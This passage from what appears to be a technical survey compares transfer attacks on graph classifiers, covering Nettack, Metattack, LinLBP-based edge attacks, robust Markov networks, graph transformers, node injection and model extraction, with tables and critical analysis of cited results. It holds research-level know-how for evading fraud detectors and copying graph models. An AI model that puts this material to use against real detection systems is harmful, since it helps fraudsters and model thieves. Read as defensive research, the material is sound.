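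The transfer ratios are closer together, at 0.52 from LinLBP to the GCN and 0.37 (0.22 / 0.59) in the other direction. The second ratio uses the GCN in place of Nettack's own surrogate, for which Wang and Gong give no figure. The ratios understate the asymmetry because Nettack was weak even on the GCN. Zügner and colleagues had used Nettack to fool the GCN on nearly every target, but their budget rule would have allowed 46 changes for the average Facebook account instead of 20.

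Against LinLBP, Nettack with a GCN surrogate did worse than a simple attack with no surrogate. The simple attack deletes links to fraudsters, then uses any of the 20 changes left over to add links to random normal accounts. It made LinLBP miss 43% of these targets, probably because many accounts have far fewer friends than the average of 44. Flipping random links made LinLBP miss 2%.

### Are the mechanisms really different?

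Wang and Gong attribute this to the different mechanisms that collective classifiers and graph neural networks use to exploit the graph. They also speculate that the GCN is more robust because its "sophisticated graph convolution" picks up higher-order correlations.

The speculation is doubtful. A standard two-layer GCN uses only nodes within two links of the target, while LinLBP's repeated rounds carry labels much further. The GCN was also not robust in general, since Nettack made it miss 64% of the targets with the same number of changes.

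The first explanation is too broad. Wang and Gong count LINE as a graph neural network, yet the LinLBP edges worked almost as well on LINE as on the detectors that pass scores. And without node features, a linear GCN is more like LinLBP than it seems. Wang and Gong don't say what they gave the GCN in place of features, but a common choice is to give every node one feature of its own. The feature table is then the identity matrix, and with two classes the surrogate's margins are

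$$\mathbf{m}=\hat{A}^2\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ holds one learned weight per node. If training starts with all the weights at zero, the first gradient step makes $\mathbf{v}$ proportional to $\hat{A}^2\mathbf{q}$, where $\mathbf{q}$ holds the same prior scores that LinLBP uses. The margins are then proportional to

$$\hat{A}^4\mathbf{q}$$

LinLBP adds up $\mathbf{q}$, $w\mathbf{A}\mathbf{q}$, $w^2\mathbf{A}^2\mathbf{q}$ and so on, so LinLBP and the GCN both spread the known labels along the links, although further training changes the GCN's weights. *Unifying Graph Convolutional Neural Networks and Label Propagation* (2020) proves a more general connection between GCNs and label propagation, another method that passes labels along links. The influence of one node's label on another node in label propagation equals, on average, the influence of that node's features in a GCN, normalised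 and added up over the layers. This result is for a given graph, so the two models can still react differently when an attacker changes the links.

### Popular friends and obscure ones

One clear remaining difference is the scaling by degree in $\hat{A}$, which gives neighbours with few links more weight in a GCN. Nettack tends to pick such neighbours. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) tested how much these links matter by splitting the nodes of five networks into ten groups by degree, adding 5% more edges between random members of two groups at a time, and training an ordinary GCN on each altered graph. Accuracy fell more when the new edges joined nodes with few links.

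LinLBP favours accounts with many friends. Suppose the attacker can befriend a normal Facebook user with 4 friends or one with 200. The moderators have labelled 100 of the 4,039 normal users, about 2.5%, so the two users have on average 0.1 and 5 friends labelled normal. Ignoring all other routes, their LinLBP scores are −0.0005 and −0.025, so the popular user is 50 times as useful to the attacker. A GCN instead gives the new link to the user with 4 friends nearly six times the weight of a link to the user with 200.

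This could explain the asymmetry. If LinLBP picks the popular user, the link still pushes the GCN in the right direction, but with about a sixth of the weight. If Nettack picks the obscure user, the link has a fiftieth of the effect on LinLBP.

But the results on the random-walk detector suggest that degrees are not the whole explanation. In that detector, a popular user collects a higher score but divides it among more friends, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the two users in the example would be about equally useful. If only degrees mattered, both sets of edges should have worked about equally well against it. Instead, the detector missed 92% of the targets with LinLBP's edges and only 33% with Nettack's.

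Some victims may also be easier to fool than others. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) found that label propagation typically changed its prediction after fewer edge changes than a GCN did, and that applying label propagation to a GCN's output made the GCN less robust too. This may partly explain why the LinLBP edges did more damage to LBP than to the GCN, but it can't explain why Nettack did the reverse.

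### What else differed between the two attacks

Nettack and the LinLBP attack differ in more than the surrogate. Nettack plans its changes for one target at a time, while the LinLBP attack plans them for all 100 targets together. The targets in this comparison were connected, so each one that escaped detection helped its neighbors escape. That matters a lot for detectors that pass scores between neighbors. The LinLBP edges made LBP miss 92% of connected targets but only 70% of random ones, while for the GCN the figures were 54% and 52%. Nettack might have trailed the LinLBP attack by less on random targets, but Wang and Gong didn't publish that comparison.

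Nettack also rejects edges that disturb the degree distribution, which the LinLBP attack doesn't do. By a rough calculation, this limit allows 20 new links around a single Facebook account but not 2,000 new links in one graph. If Wang and Gong put the changes for all the targets into one graph, Nettack would have had to offset many of the additions with deletions. That would help explain why it was weak on the GCN. It is a less convincing explanation for the gap between 0.64 on the GCN and 0.22 on LinLBP, because both victims received the same edges.

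The missing node features may have mattered too. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) attacked the features instead of the links. It splits the best change into a part that depends only on the nodes' degrees and a part that depends on the GCN's learned weights. On Cora-ML, where the features are continuous and different architectures learn similar weights, its transfer ratios were between 0.98 and 1.02. On graphs with yes-or-no features, where the learned weights differ, they fell to between 0.21 and 0.69. So even between graph neural networks, transfer can depend on whether the features lead the models to learn similar weights. A GCN without features has only the links and 200 labels to learn from, and one with informative features might rank the attacks differently.

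Retraining is a less likely cause. LINE, DeepWalk and node2vec have to learn their vectors from the altered graph, and JWP relearns its weights. Wang and Gong don't state whether the GCN kept its old weights, but Zügner and colleagues found that direct attacks with Nettack succeeded on nearly all targets whether or not the model was retrained.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) deleted the edges whose removal would most damage an approximation of DeepWalk. They then retrained every victim and measured its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The table gives the change in percent.

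| Network and edges removed | DeepWalk | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 250 | −4.0 | −5.8 | −3.3 |
| Cora, 500 | −4.7 | −9.0 | −2.3 |
| Citeseer, 250 | −5.7 | −5.0 | −2.2 |
| Citeseer, 500 | −11.5 | −6.3 | −8.6 |

On Cora, the attacks hurt label propagation more than DeepWalk itself, and hurt the GCN least. That resembles Wang and Gong's finding that the GCN is less affected by edges chosen for another model. But removing 500 edges from Citeseer hurt the GCN more than it hurt label propagation. These attacks only deleted edges and targeted the whole network, so they are not a close replication.

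The GCN's results also seem to be noisy. When Bojchevski and Günnemann removed edges from Cora by a simple measure of their importance, the GCN lost 6.3% with 250 edges removed but only 0.6% with 500 removed. Nettack's lead on the GCN in Wang and Gong's comparison, 64 targets out of 100 against 54, could easily be chance, but the gap on LBP, 28 against 92, is too large to be chance.

All of the Nettack figures come from one small, dense graph in which the fraudsters are copies of the normal users. On that graph, the edges Nettack chose worked poorly against LinLBP and its relatives, but the figures don't show how much of this was due to the surrogate rather than to Nettack's search method or degree rule. Testing that would mean changing only the model and keeping the targets, budget and search method fixed, for example by running Nettack's greedy search on LinLBP scores.

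## When surrogate and victim belong to different model families

In Wang and Gong's tests, edges chosen with LinLBP worked better against a GCN than Nettack's edges did against LinLBP, but the graphs had no informative node features and the detectors had no defences. In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) similarly tested transfer between a GCN and a Markov network on graphs of documents, but they had trained the Markov network to withstand changes to the links.

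### A model that rewards agreement

A Markov network gives every possible labelling of the whole graph a score and picks the labelling with the highest one. In an associative Markov network, a link earns a reward if the two nodes it joins have the same label, and nothing otherwise. The score of a labelling $\mathbf{y}$ is

$$S(\mathbf{y})=\sum_{i}a_i(y_i)\;+\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)\text{ with }y_i=y_j}r(y_i)$$

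where $a_i(k)$ measures how well node $i$'s own features fit label $k$, and $r(k)$, which is never negative, is the reward for a link between two nodes with label $k$. The network learns the feature weights and the rewards from labelled data.

Suppose a news article's own words favour "other" over "trade" by 1 point, but it is linked to three articles labelled "trade", and each link adds 0.5 to the score of the linked article's label. If the other articles keep their labels, "trade" scores 1.5 and "other" scores 1, so the network labels the article "trade". An attacker can change the label to "other" by deleting two of the links, which lowers "trade" to 0.5, or by adding links to two articles labelled "other", which raises "other" to 2.

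The associative Markov network is closer to LinLBP than to a GCN. LinLBP approximates loopy belief propagation, which is one way of finding likely labels in a Markov network. In both models, a link counts the same however many other links the neighbour has. Unlike LinLBP, the associative Markov network uses node features and learns how much weight to give a link.

### Training against the worst set of links

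Ordinary training looks for weights with which the correct labelling beats every other labelling, by a margin that grows with the number of nodes the other labelling gets wrong. In 2013, Torkamani and Lowd developed a version that is robust against an attacker who changes the nodes' features. Zhou and Vorobeychik did the same for an attacker who changes the links. For deletions, they solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\tfrac12\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2+C\max_{\mathbf{y},\,\mathbf{e}}\Big[\Delta(\mathbf{y})-\big(S(\hat{\mathbf{y}};\mathbf{e})-S(\mathbf{y};\mathbf{e})\big)\Big]$$

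$\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the correct labelling, $\Delta(\mathbf{y})$ is the number of nodes that $\mathbf{y}$ mislabels, and $\mathbf{e}$ is the set of links that remain after the attacker has used up a deletion budget. The expression in square brackets is the shortfall in the correct labelling's margin. The inner level maximizes this shortfall over labellings and deletions, and the outer level sets the weights to keep it small. The constant $C$ sets how much a shortfall matters compared with large weights.

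The inner problem is too large to solve exactly. An attacker who may delete 100 of 1,000 links has about $10^{139}$ options, and each has its own worst labelling. Zhou and Vorobeychik simplify the problem in three steps.

1. For each link and label, the score contains a product of three yes-or-no values: whether each of the two nodes has the label, and whether the link survives. They replace the product with a number $z$ that may not exceed any of the three. The rewards are never negative and the inner level maximises, so $z$ rises to the smallest of the three values, which equals their product if all are 0 or 1.
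2. They let every value be a fraction between 0 and 1. The inner problem is then a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.
3. They replace the linear program with its dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Both levels now minimise, so they merge into a single convex problem.

The fractions in step 2 give the attacker options that don't exist in reality. For example, if the two labels have equal rewards, a link between two nodes that are each half "trade" and half "other" earns the same reward as a link between two nodes that agree completely. The network therefore trains against an attacker at least as strong as any real one. The worst shortfall in the simplified problem is at least as large as the real one, so the convex problem gives an upper bound on the true objective.

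Zhou and Vorobeychik also prove a limit on how far the bound can be from the true optimum. With two classes, the gap is at most

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\,C\,|E|\,\epsilon$$

where $|E|$ is the number of links and $\epsilon$ is the largest reward for a link in the optimal network. Since the links can add at most $|E|\epsilon$ to any labelling's score, this allows an error of five-sixths of everything the links could contribute. The guarantee is weak, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

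The same linear program produces attacks on a trained network. The attacker solves it with the weights fixed, rounds the labels to integers, and deletes links that support the correct labelling but not the rounded one. A stronger version also adds links, but only between nodes of different classes, because a link within a class would help the classifier. This attacker needs to know the true labels.

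After a small share of the links had changed, the ordinary associative Markov network was less accurate than a linear classifier that ignored the links. The robust network remained more accurate than that classifier even after much larger changes.

### Metattack: differentiating through the training

To attack the GCN, Zhou and Vorobeychik used Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019). Unlike Nettack, Metattack is designed to lower accuracy across the whole graph, and it accounts for the victim's retraining. It treats the graph as a hyperparameter, like the learning rate, and optimises it through the training process.

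Its surrogate is Nettack's linear GCN. The surrogate starts with weights $\theta_0$ and trains for $T$ steps, each of which depends on the adjacency matrix $A$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t;A)$$

The meta-gradient is the derivative of the attacker's loss after the last step with respect to $A$. It includes an edge's direct effect on the predictions and its indirect effect through all the weight updates.

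The indirect effect can matter even if the direct effect is zero. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, which starts at 0, and one training node whose features, after averaging with its neighbours', equal $h$. The model should output 1 for this node, so its training loss is $\tfrac12(wh-1)^2$. One training step with $\alpha=1$ changes $w$ from 0 to $h$. A test node elsewhere with an averaged feature of 1 then gets the score $h$. If the attacker adds an edge that lowers $h$ from 1 to 0.5, the test node's score halves, although nothing near that node has changed. If $w$ were fixed, the gradient of the test node's score with respect to this edge would be zero.

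The full attack runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use its predictions as stand-ins for the unknown labels.
2. Train a new surrogate on the current graph, and compute the meta-gradient of its loss on those predicted labels for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse the sign for pairs that already have a link, since the attacker can only delete those.
4. Flip the pair with the highest value that doesn't disconnect a node or disturb the degree distribution, and return to step 2 until the budget is used up.

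Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the edges and retrained three kinds of victim. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that each victim misclassified before and after the attack.

| Network | GCN | Column Network | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 → 24.5 | 17.3 → 20.3 | 20.3 → 28.1 |
| Citeseer | 28.5 → 34.6 | 28.3 → 32.2 | 34.8 → 34.6 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 → 22.5 | 7.6 → 17.9 | 5.3 → 59.0 |

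Relative to the GCN's rise, the Column Network's transfer ratio was between 0.38 and 0.64. DeepWalk's was 0.99 on Cora-ML, about zero on Citeseer and 3.3 on PolBlogs, where it ended up less accurate than random guessing. The transfer ratio between the same two kinds of model can therefore vary widely from graph to graph.

Most of the damage to the GCN came from training on the altered graph. After Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, a GCN trained on the clean graph still had an accuracy of 83%, down from 85% before the attack. A GCN trained on the altered graph reached only 52%, even when it was tested on the clean graph.

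### The exchange on Reuters and WebKB

Zhou and Vorobeychik's main comparison used two graphs. The Reuters graph has 862 news articles and 1,860 links, and the task is to separate articles about trade from articles about oil, grain and currencies. The WebKB graph has 877 university web pages and 2,282 links, and the task is to pick out students' pages. The links in both graphs are artificial and connect each document to the three others with the most similar words.

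Metattack severely damaged the GCN on both graphs but left the robust Markov network's accuracy almost unchanged. The edges that Zhou and Vorobeychik chose with their attack on Markov networks also did considerable damage to the GCN. Results were similar on parts of the Cora and Citeseer citation networks, although Metattack was far more effective against the GCN there than their attack was.

This looks like a clear case of attacks that transfer in one direction only, but the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the model families. The Markov network had undergone robust training, and they don't report how an ordinary one fares under Metattack. Roughly 87% of the changes that Metattack makes on Cora-ML are insertions between classes or deletions within a class, and these are the changes that robust training against added and deleted links prepares for. (A GCN with adversarial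 training also failed under Metattack, so robust training doesn't always help, but that was a different method on a different model.)

The attack also differed between the two models. The GCN trained and predicted on a single graph, whereas the Markov network trained on one graph and labelled another, with no links between them. Metattack altered each graph separately, so in the test graph it chose edges that would spoil a model's training on that graph, but the Markov network never trained on it. Such edges may do little harm to a model with weights learned elsewhere, judging by the GCN that kept its clean weights.

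The graphs also suited a model that can rely on features instead of links. The links in Reuters and WebKB come from the documents' words, which the attacker couldn't change, so a classifier that gives less weight to the links loses little information. Most documents also have similar numbers of links, so the GCN's scaling by degree, one of its main differences from LinLBP, has almost no effect.

The damage in the other direction is easier to interpret because the GCN had no special protection. But an attacker who knows the true labels and links nodes of different classes would probably harm any model that relies on neighbours being alike, whichever surrogate is used to choose the pairs.

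### Attention networks: tougher or more fragile?

A graph attention network (GAT) learns from the features how much weight to give each neighbour, whereas the weights a GCN gives neighbours depend only on node degrees. A GAT could therefore in principle give little weight to an unsuitable neighbour that an attacker adds.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this and other designs in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of them lost when Metattack changed 10% of the edges. The linear GCN has the same form as Metattack's usual surrogate. APPNP spreads predictions over many steps but mixes each node's own prediction back in at every one.

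| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 9.0 | 11.7 | 4.9 | 26.1 |
| Linear GCN | 12.1 | 11.9 | −1.2 | 22.6 |
| GAT | 10.8 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 21.2 |
| APPNP | 10.2 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 11.9 |

Attention made little difference here. More surprisingly, the linear GCN became slightly more accurate on PubMed. It has the same architecture as the surrogate, which evidently doesn't guarantee that a victim is vulnerable.

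The GAT did better in other tests. After Nettack changed two edges per target on Cora, the GAT was 82% accurate and the GCN 66%. Wu, Cui and colleagues used Metattack to compute edge changes on one design and applied them to the others. GAT and APPNP were the least affected victims, but the changes computed on GAT did the most damage to other models.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) got the opposite result in *Attack by Unlearning*. Privacy laws let people demand the deletion of their data, and companies can avoid full retraining by adjusting a trained model so that it approximately "unlearns" the deleted nodes. The attacker adds fake nodes to the training graph and later requests their deletion. The attacker chooses the nodes' features and links so that the model works normally until the unlearning and fails afterwards, computing them on a two-layer GCN and approximating the unlearning by a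 single gradient step.

The fake nodes made up 5% of the graph and had five links each. With one common unlearning method, the GCN's accuracy fell from 82% to 61% on Cora and from 74% to 21% on Citeseer. A linear GCN lost about as much accuracy, and a GAT lost more, falling close to chance on Cora. The transfer ratio from GCN to GAT on Cora must have been well above 1.

Zhang, Wang and Wang conclude that the attack exploits weaknesses common to models that pass messages along links. Another possible explanation is that the GAT is more fragile when an unlearning method adjusts its weights. With a different unlearning method, the GCN lost 31 percentage points on Cora when randomly generated nodes were removed, compared with 35 for the optimised nodes. The unlearning therefore caused most of that drop, and optimising the nodes on the surrogate added little. The attack also works differently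 from Metattack and Nettack, so the results for GAT don't necessarily conflict.

### Graph transformers

In a graph transformer, every node can use information from every other node, whether or not a link joins them. The links still affect the calculation. Graphormer, for example, adjusts the attention between two nodes according to the length of the shortest path between them, and other models use random walks or the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. One new link can shorten the paths between many pairs of distant nodes. A two-layer GCN surrogate can't predict this effect because it passes information across at most two links.

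Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, compared attacks that use edges chosen on a GCN with attacks they designed for each of five transformers. The transformer-specific attacks require smooth versions of the transformers' components. For shortest paths, they set the length of a link with strength 0.1 to 10, so a weak link hardly affects the distances and one at full strength has its normal length of 1.

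On a fake-news task, each graph shows how users retweeted a story, and the attacker adds retweets by existing users from other graphs. In most cases, attacks designed for the victim were much stronger than attacks computed on the GCN, and changing 2% of the edges could halve a transformer's accuracy. Attacks computed on one transformer also transferred to another better than the GCN attacks did, and sometimes beat the attack designed for the victim. But this comparison favours transformers as surrogates because it takes the best of up to eight attacks per victim, and a real attacker wouldn't know which attack would work best.

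An exception came on a second task, classifying discussion threads, where the edges chosen using the GCN did more damage to a transformer called SAN than the attack designed for SAN did. Foth and colleagues suspect that their approximation of SAN's eigenvectors added noise to the gradient, or that SAN is harder to optimise against. A surrogate from another family can thus yield a stronger attack than the victim itself if the surrogate's gradient is easier to follow.

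### Graph foundation models

The same thing happened with a graph foundation model, which is trained once and then works on new graphs from many fields. Such a model first converts any graph into a common representation. Kumar and Mishra (2026) attacked six of these models in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*. One of them, OpenGraph, factorises the adjacency matrix to summarise the main patterns of links, then passes the result to a transformer.

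The table shows what share of its accuracy OpenGraph lost when the attacker changed 20% of the edges. Like Wang and Gong's attack, the projected-gradient attack uses fractional edge changes during the search.

| How the attacker chose the edges | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack on a GCN | 23% | 26% | – |
| Projected gradient on a GCN | 25% | 23% | 63% |
| Attack designed for OpenGraph | 4% | 17% | 30% |
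| At random | 9% | 10% | 6% |

The attack designed for OpenGraph had full access to the victim but did worse than random changes on Cora, so it was a poor measure of how vulnerable OpenGraph is. Metattack's edges also worked without retraining here, perhaps because OpenGraph recomputes its representation from the altered links.

AnyGraph resembles OpenGraph more than the GCN does, since it also factorises the adjacency matrix, but it was a worse surrogate. Edges chosen using AnyGraph reduced OpenGraph's accuracy by only 9% to 10% on Cora and Citeseer, barely more than random edges did in the same test. One likely reason is that AnyGraph's task was to predict missing links, so the attacker optimised for a different kind of error.

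Kumar and Mishra also tested transfer between datasets, using models that represent nodes by their text. They computed one shift of the representation on Cora and applied it to other graphs. The shift reduced the accuracy of one model, OFA, by 43% on PubMed, another citation network. It reduced the accuracy of another, ZeroG, by 72% on Citeseer but by only 1% on PubMed and 5% on Reddit posts, where a random shift reduced it at least as much.

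Restricting the shift to 16 directions shared by the datasets reduced the damage on Cora from 76% to 51% but raised it on PubMed from 6% to 22%. The strongest attack on the source again did not transfer best. These shifts change the model's internal representation directly, which an attacker who controls only text and links can't do. The results therefore suggest what might transfer but don't demonstrate a practical attack.

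### What the transferable changes have in common

The GCN, the associative Markov network and DeepWalk all work best when linked nodes are alike. Most of Metattack's changes reduce this similarity. On Cora-ML, 71% of its changes added links between nodes of different classes, and 15% removed links between nodes of the same class.

Zügner and Günnemann also made random changes of these two kinds, using the true labels, which roughly shows how much damage the loss of similarity does on its own. On Cora-ML, random changes raised error by 18% as much as Metattack did for the GCN, 23% as much for the Column Network and 32% as much for DeepWalk. On Citeseer, they raised DeepWalk's error from 34.8% to 39.1%, whereas the edges Metattack chose had no effect on it. The loss of similarity thus harmed all three models, but choosing the edges with a GCN added damage less reliably outside the GCN's family.

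Models can also share a weak point in the data. One of Foth and colleagues' tasks used artificial graphs with six clusters and one labelled node in each, so every model had to learn from those nodes which cluster was which. Most of the changes in their attacks involved these nodes, and edges chosen on the GCN transferred well to the transformers. When they protected the links of the labelled nodes, the attacks became much weaker.

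An ordinary associative Markov network also relies on neighbours being similar, so Metattack's edges would probably have harmed it. Zhou and Vorobeychik's attack makes the same two kinds of change, and it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy below that of a classifier that ignores links.

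## Making the surrogate a closer copy: different training and queries to the victim

If a GCN surrogate predicts other kinds of classifier poorly, the attacker can keep the attack method and change the surrogate. The attacker can train the surrogate so that its gradient depends less on the peculiarities of that one model, or query the victim and train on the victim's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did with commercial image classifiers.

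### Keeping the graph's distances

A GCN chooses a node's label from the node's embedding, a vector it has learned. Training rewards only correct labels, so it pulls the embeddings of each class together and need not preserve which nodes were close in the graph. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* that this makes the surrogate's gradient less useful against other models. Suppose a paper about neural networks is close to several theory papers in the citation graph and far from any genetics paper. Getting it misclassified as theory is probably the easiest attack. But if the surrogate places its embedding near those of the genetics papers, the gradient will point towards adding links to genetics papers, which may not work on a victim that arranges the classes differently.

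Their method, SRLIM, adds a second term to the surrogate's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\left[a_{ij}\ln\frac{a_{ij}}{b_{ij}}+(1-a_{ij})\ln\frac{1-a_{ij}}{1-b_{ij}}\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. $a_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar nodes $i$ and $j$ are in the original graph. The attacker finds the shortest path between the two nodes, adds up the lengths of its links (which depend on the features of the nodes they join), and converts the total into a similarity that falls with distance. $b_{ij}$ comes from the same calculation with embeddings in place of features. If two nodes have a similarity of 0.8 in the graph and 0.7 in the embedding, the penalty is 0.03. If their similarity in the embedding is only 0.2, the penalty is 0.83. The method is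 named after isometric mappings, which preserve distances.

SRLIM chooses its edges with the search procedure of EpoAtk, a refinement of Metattack that evaluates candidate changes before accepting them. EpoAtk uses an ordinary GCN surrogate, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the surrogate. The table gives the percentage of nodes that retrained victims misclassified after each attack changed 5% of the edges. ChebNet, a forerunner of the GCN, can combine information from several links away in one layer.

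| Network and victim | Before | Ordinary surrogate | SRLIM surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GCN | 32.2 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Cora, GCN | 18.9 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Cora-ML, GCN | 17.7 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| Citeseer, ChebNet | 31.5 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| Cora, ChebNet | 20.6 | 24.0 | 25.1 |
| Cora-ML, ChebNet | 18.2 | 19.5 | 19.6 |

With smaller budgets, the gain was between 0.3 and 2.5 percentage points on the GCN and between −0.2 and 0.7 on ChebNet. Liu and colleagues call even a gain of 0.1 significant, but they give no standard deviations, so any one of the smaller differences could be due to chance. But the new surrogate did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons, which suggests the gain is real.

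SRLIM's improvement is small compared with the problem it is meant to solve. On Cora, the edges chosen with the ordinary surrogate raised the GCN's error by 10.7 points but ChebNet's by only 3.4, and SRLIM recovered about one point of that seven-point gap. On Cora-ML, Metattack with an ordinary surrogate raised ChebNet's error to 21.2%, more than SRLIM did, so the attack method mattered more there than the surrogate.

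*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) also got its improvement from the attack method. It kept an ordinary GCN surrogate and corrected how the attack spreads its budget over the nodes. Across three citation networks with 5% of the edges changed, it beat the next-best attack by 0.2 to 3.4 points on GAT victims and by 1.7 to 4.3 points on GraphSAGE, another graph neural network.

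It is also unclear why SRLIM helps. In Liu and colleagues' plots, the embeddings of two ordinary GCNs with different starting weights looked quite different, while those of two SRLIM surrogates looked alike. An attacker who trains only one surrogate would benefit from that stability even if the graph's distances didn't matter in themselves.

### Making the surrogate slightly worse

Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks*, change the surrogate after it has finished training. Their attacker leaves existing nodes and links alone and adds up to 200 new nodes with up to 500 links, much as a fraudster might open new accounts. The method is called MDTA, for "margin, direction and transferability aware". It first shifts the surrogate's trained weights $\theta$ to

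$$\tilde{\theta}=\arg\max_{\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert\le\rho}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss on node $i$, with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The attacker thus moves the weights by a distance of at most 0.2, in whichever direction makes the surrogate worst at its job. The attacker then holds the shifted weights fixed and chooses the new nodes' features to maximise

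$$\text{margin}-\gamma\cos(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}_0)$$

The margin, as in Nettack, is how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the correct one. Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the surrogate's current output, and $\mathbf{z}_0$ is its output when the new nodes had their random initial features. The second term, with $\gamma=0.1$, pushes the search away from its starting point, and the attacker drops it for the last part of the search.

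The idea behind the shift is that training leaves the surrogate at the bottom of a narrow valley in its loss, and the valley's exact shape differs from model to model, so an attack computed there may exploit details that the victim doesn't share. Jain and Dutta illustrate this with a sketch in which weights that are worse for the surrogate are better for the victim. This isn't guaranteed to happen, but they also measured how sharply the loss curves in different directions and found that a small shift made the surrogate's curvature more like the victim's.

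They ran the attack with and without the shift, and with and without the second term of the objective. The table gives the victims' percentage accuracy after the attack, so lower figures are better for the attacker. The surrogate and victim were separate models even when they had the same architecture.

| Network, surrogate → victim | Margin only | Margin only, shifted weights | Both terms | Both terms, shifted weights (MDTA) |
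|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN → GCN | 32.7 | 31.9 | 21.0 | 20.4 |
| Cora, GCN → GAT | 35.4 | 32.5 | 22.9 | 22.0 |
| Cora, GAT → GCN | 36.7 | 34.2 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Cora, GAT → GAT | 34.2 | 34.0 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| Citeseer, GCN → GCN | 20.2 | 19.6 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| Citeseer, GCN → GAT | 21.5 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| Citeseer, GAT → GCN | 22.0 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 |
| Citeseer, GAT → GAT | 20.9 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 18.6 |

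The shift helped the attacker in all sixteen comparisons. The average gain was 1.8 points when the architectures differed and 0.8 when they matched, as one would expect if the shift removes some of the surrogate's peculiarities. On Cora, however, the attacker gained 12 to 14 points from adding the second term to the objective, far more than from any change to the surrogate.

This result suggests that a closer copy doesn't always make a better attack. The attacker picks the shift to make the surrogate classify the labelled nodes less accurately, so the surrogate probably also agrees less often with a reasonably accurate victim. Yet attacks computed on it transfer better. With a much larger shift, though, the surrogate's accuracy drops a lot and transfer gets worse. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) used a similar idea on images, where stopping the surrogate's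 training early could produce better attacks.

### Training on the victim's answers

SRLIM and MDTA use no information about the victim, which limits how well they can do. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compared gradient attacks computed on the victim with the same attacks computed on a surrogate. The attacks computed on the victim did significantly better in most cases, which the paper attributes to the difference in architecture between the two models.

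In model extraction, the attacker tries to close this gap by training the surrogate on the victim's predictions. This is simple for images, because each image is a complete query. A graph classifier's prediction for one node also depends on the node's neighbours, so the attacker needs to know or invent the links around every node in a query. *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks* (2019), an early attempt, repeatedly altered a piece of the victim's own graph, had the victim label each version, and trained a GCN on all of them. The copy agreed with the victim on about 80% of nodes. Adding a few nodes often changed none of the labels nearby, so the attacker learned nothing from the query.

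*Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) sorted extraction attacks by how much of the graph's features and links the attacker already has. Most reached about 80% fidelity. The best, in which the attacker's data most resembled the victim's training data, reached about 90% on Cora. Links made a large difference even when the attacker had to generate the missing ones, as one such copy reached 79.8% accuracy on Cora, compared with 57.7% for a network trained on the same labels from the features alone.

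More recent methods need fewer queries. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), the attacker trains the part of the surrogate that computes embeddings on an unlabelled graph similar to the victim's. The attacker queries the victim only to train a small network that turns embeddings into labels. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) copied a model pretrained on five large datasets by querying it with three public datasets, and the copy performed about as well as the original.

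### GraphIP-Bench: how close the copies get

These studies used different graphs, budgets and assumptions, so their figures are hard to compare. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve extraction attacks and twelve defences under one protocol, on ten graphs and three architectures (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE). GraphSAGE learns how to combine the features of a node's neighbours and keeps the result separate from the node's own features. The attacker sees only the victim's outputs and doesn't know its architecture, weights or training data. The budget ranges from 0.05 to 1 times the number of nodes in the graph. They measured fidelity on test nodes.

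Copying a graph neural network turned out to be cheap. With the simplest attack, called MEA0, which trains on the labels that the victim returns, 54 queries on Cora gave 68.5% fidelity and 2,031 queries gave 87.5%. After that the curve was almost flat. Even an attacker who queried all 2,708 nodes reached only 88.7%. (The protocol calls for separate query and test nodes, which is impossible at that budget.)

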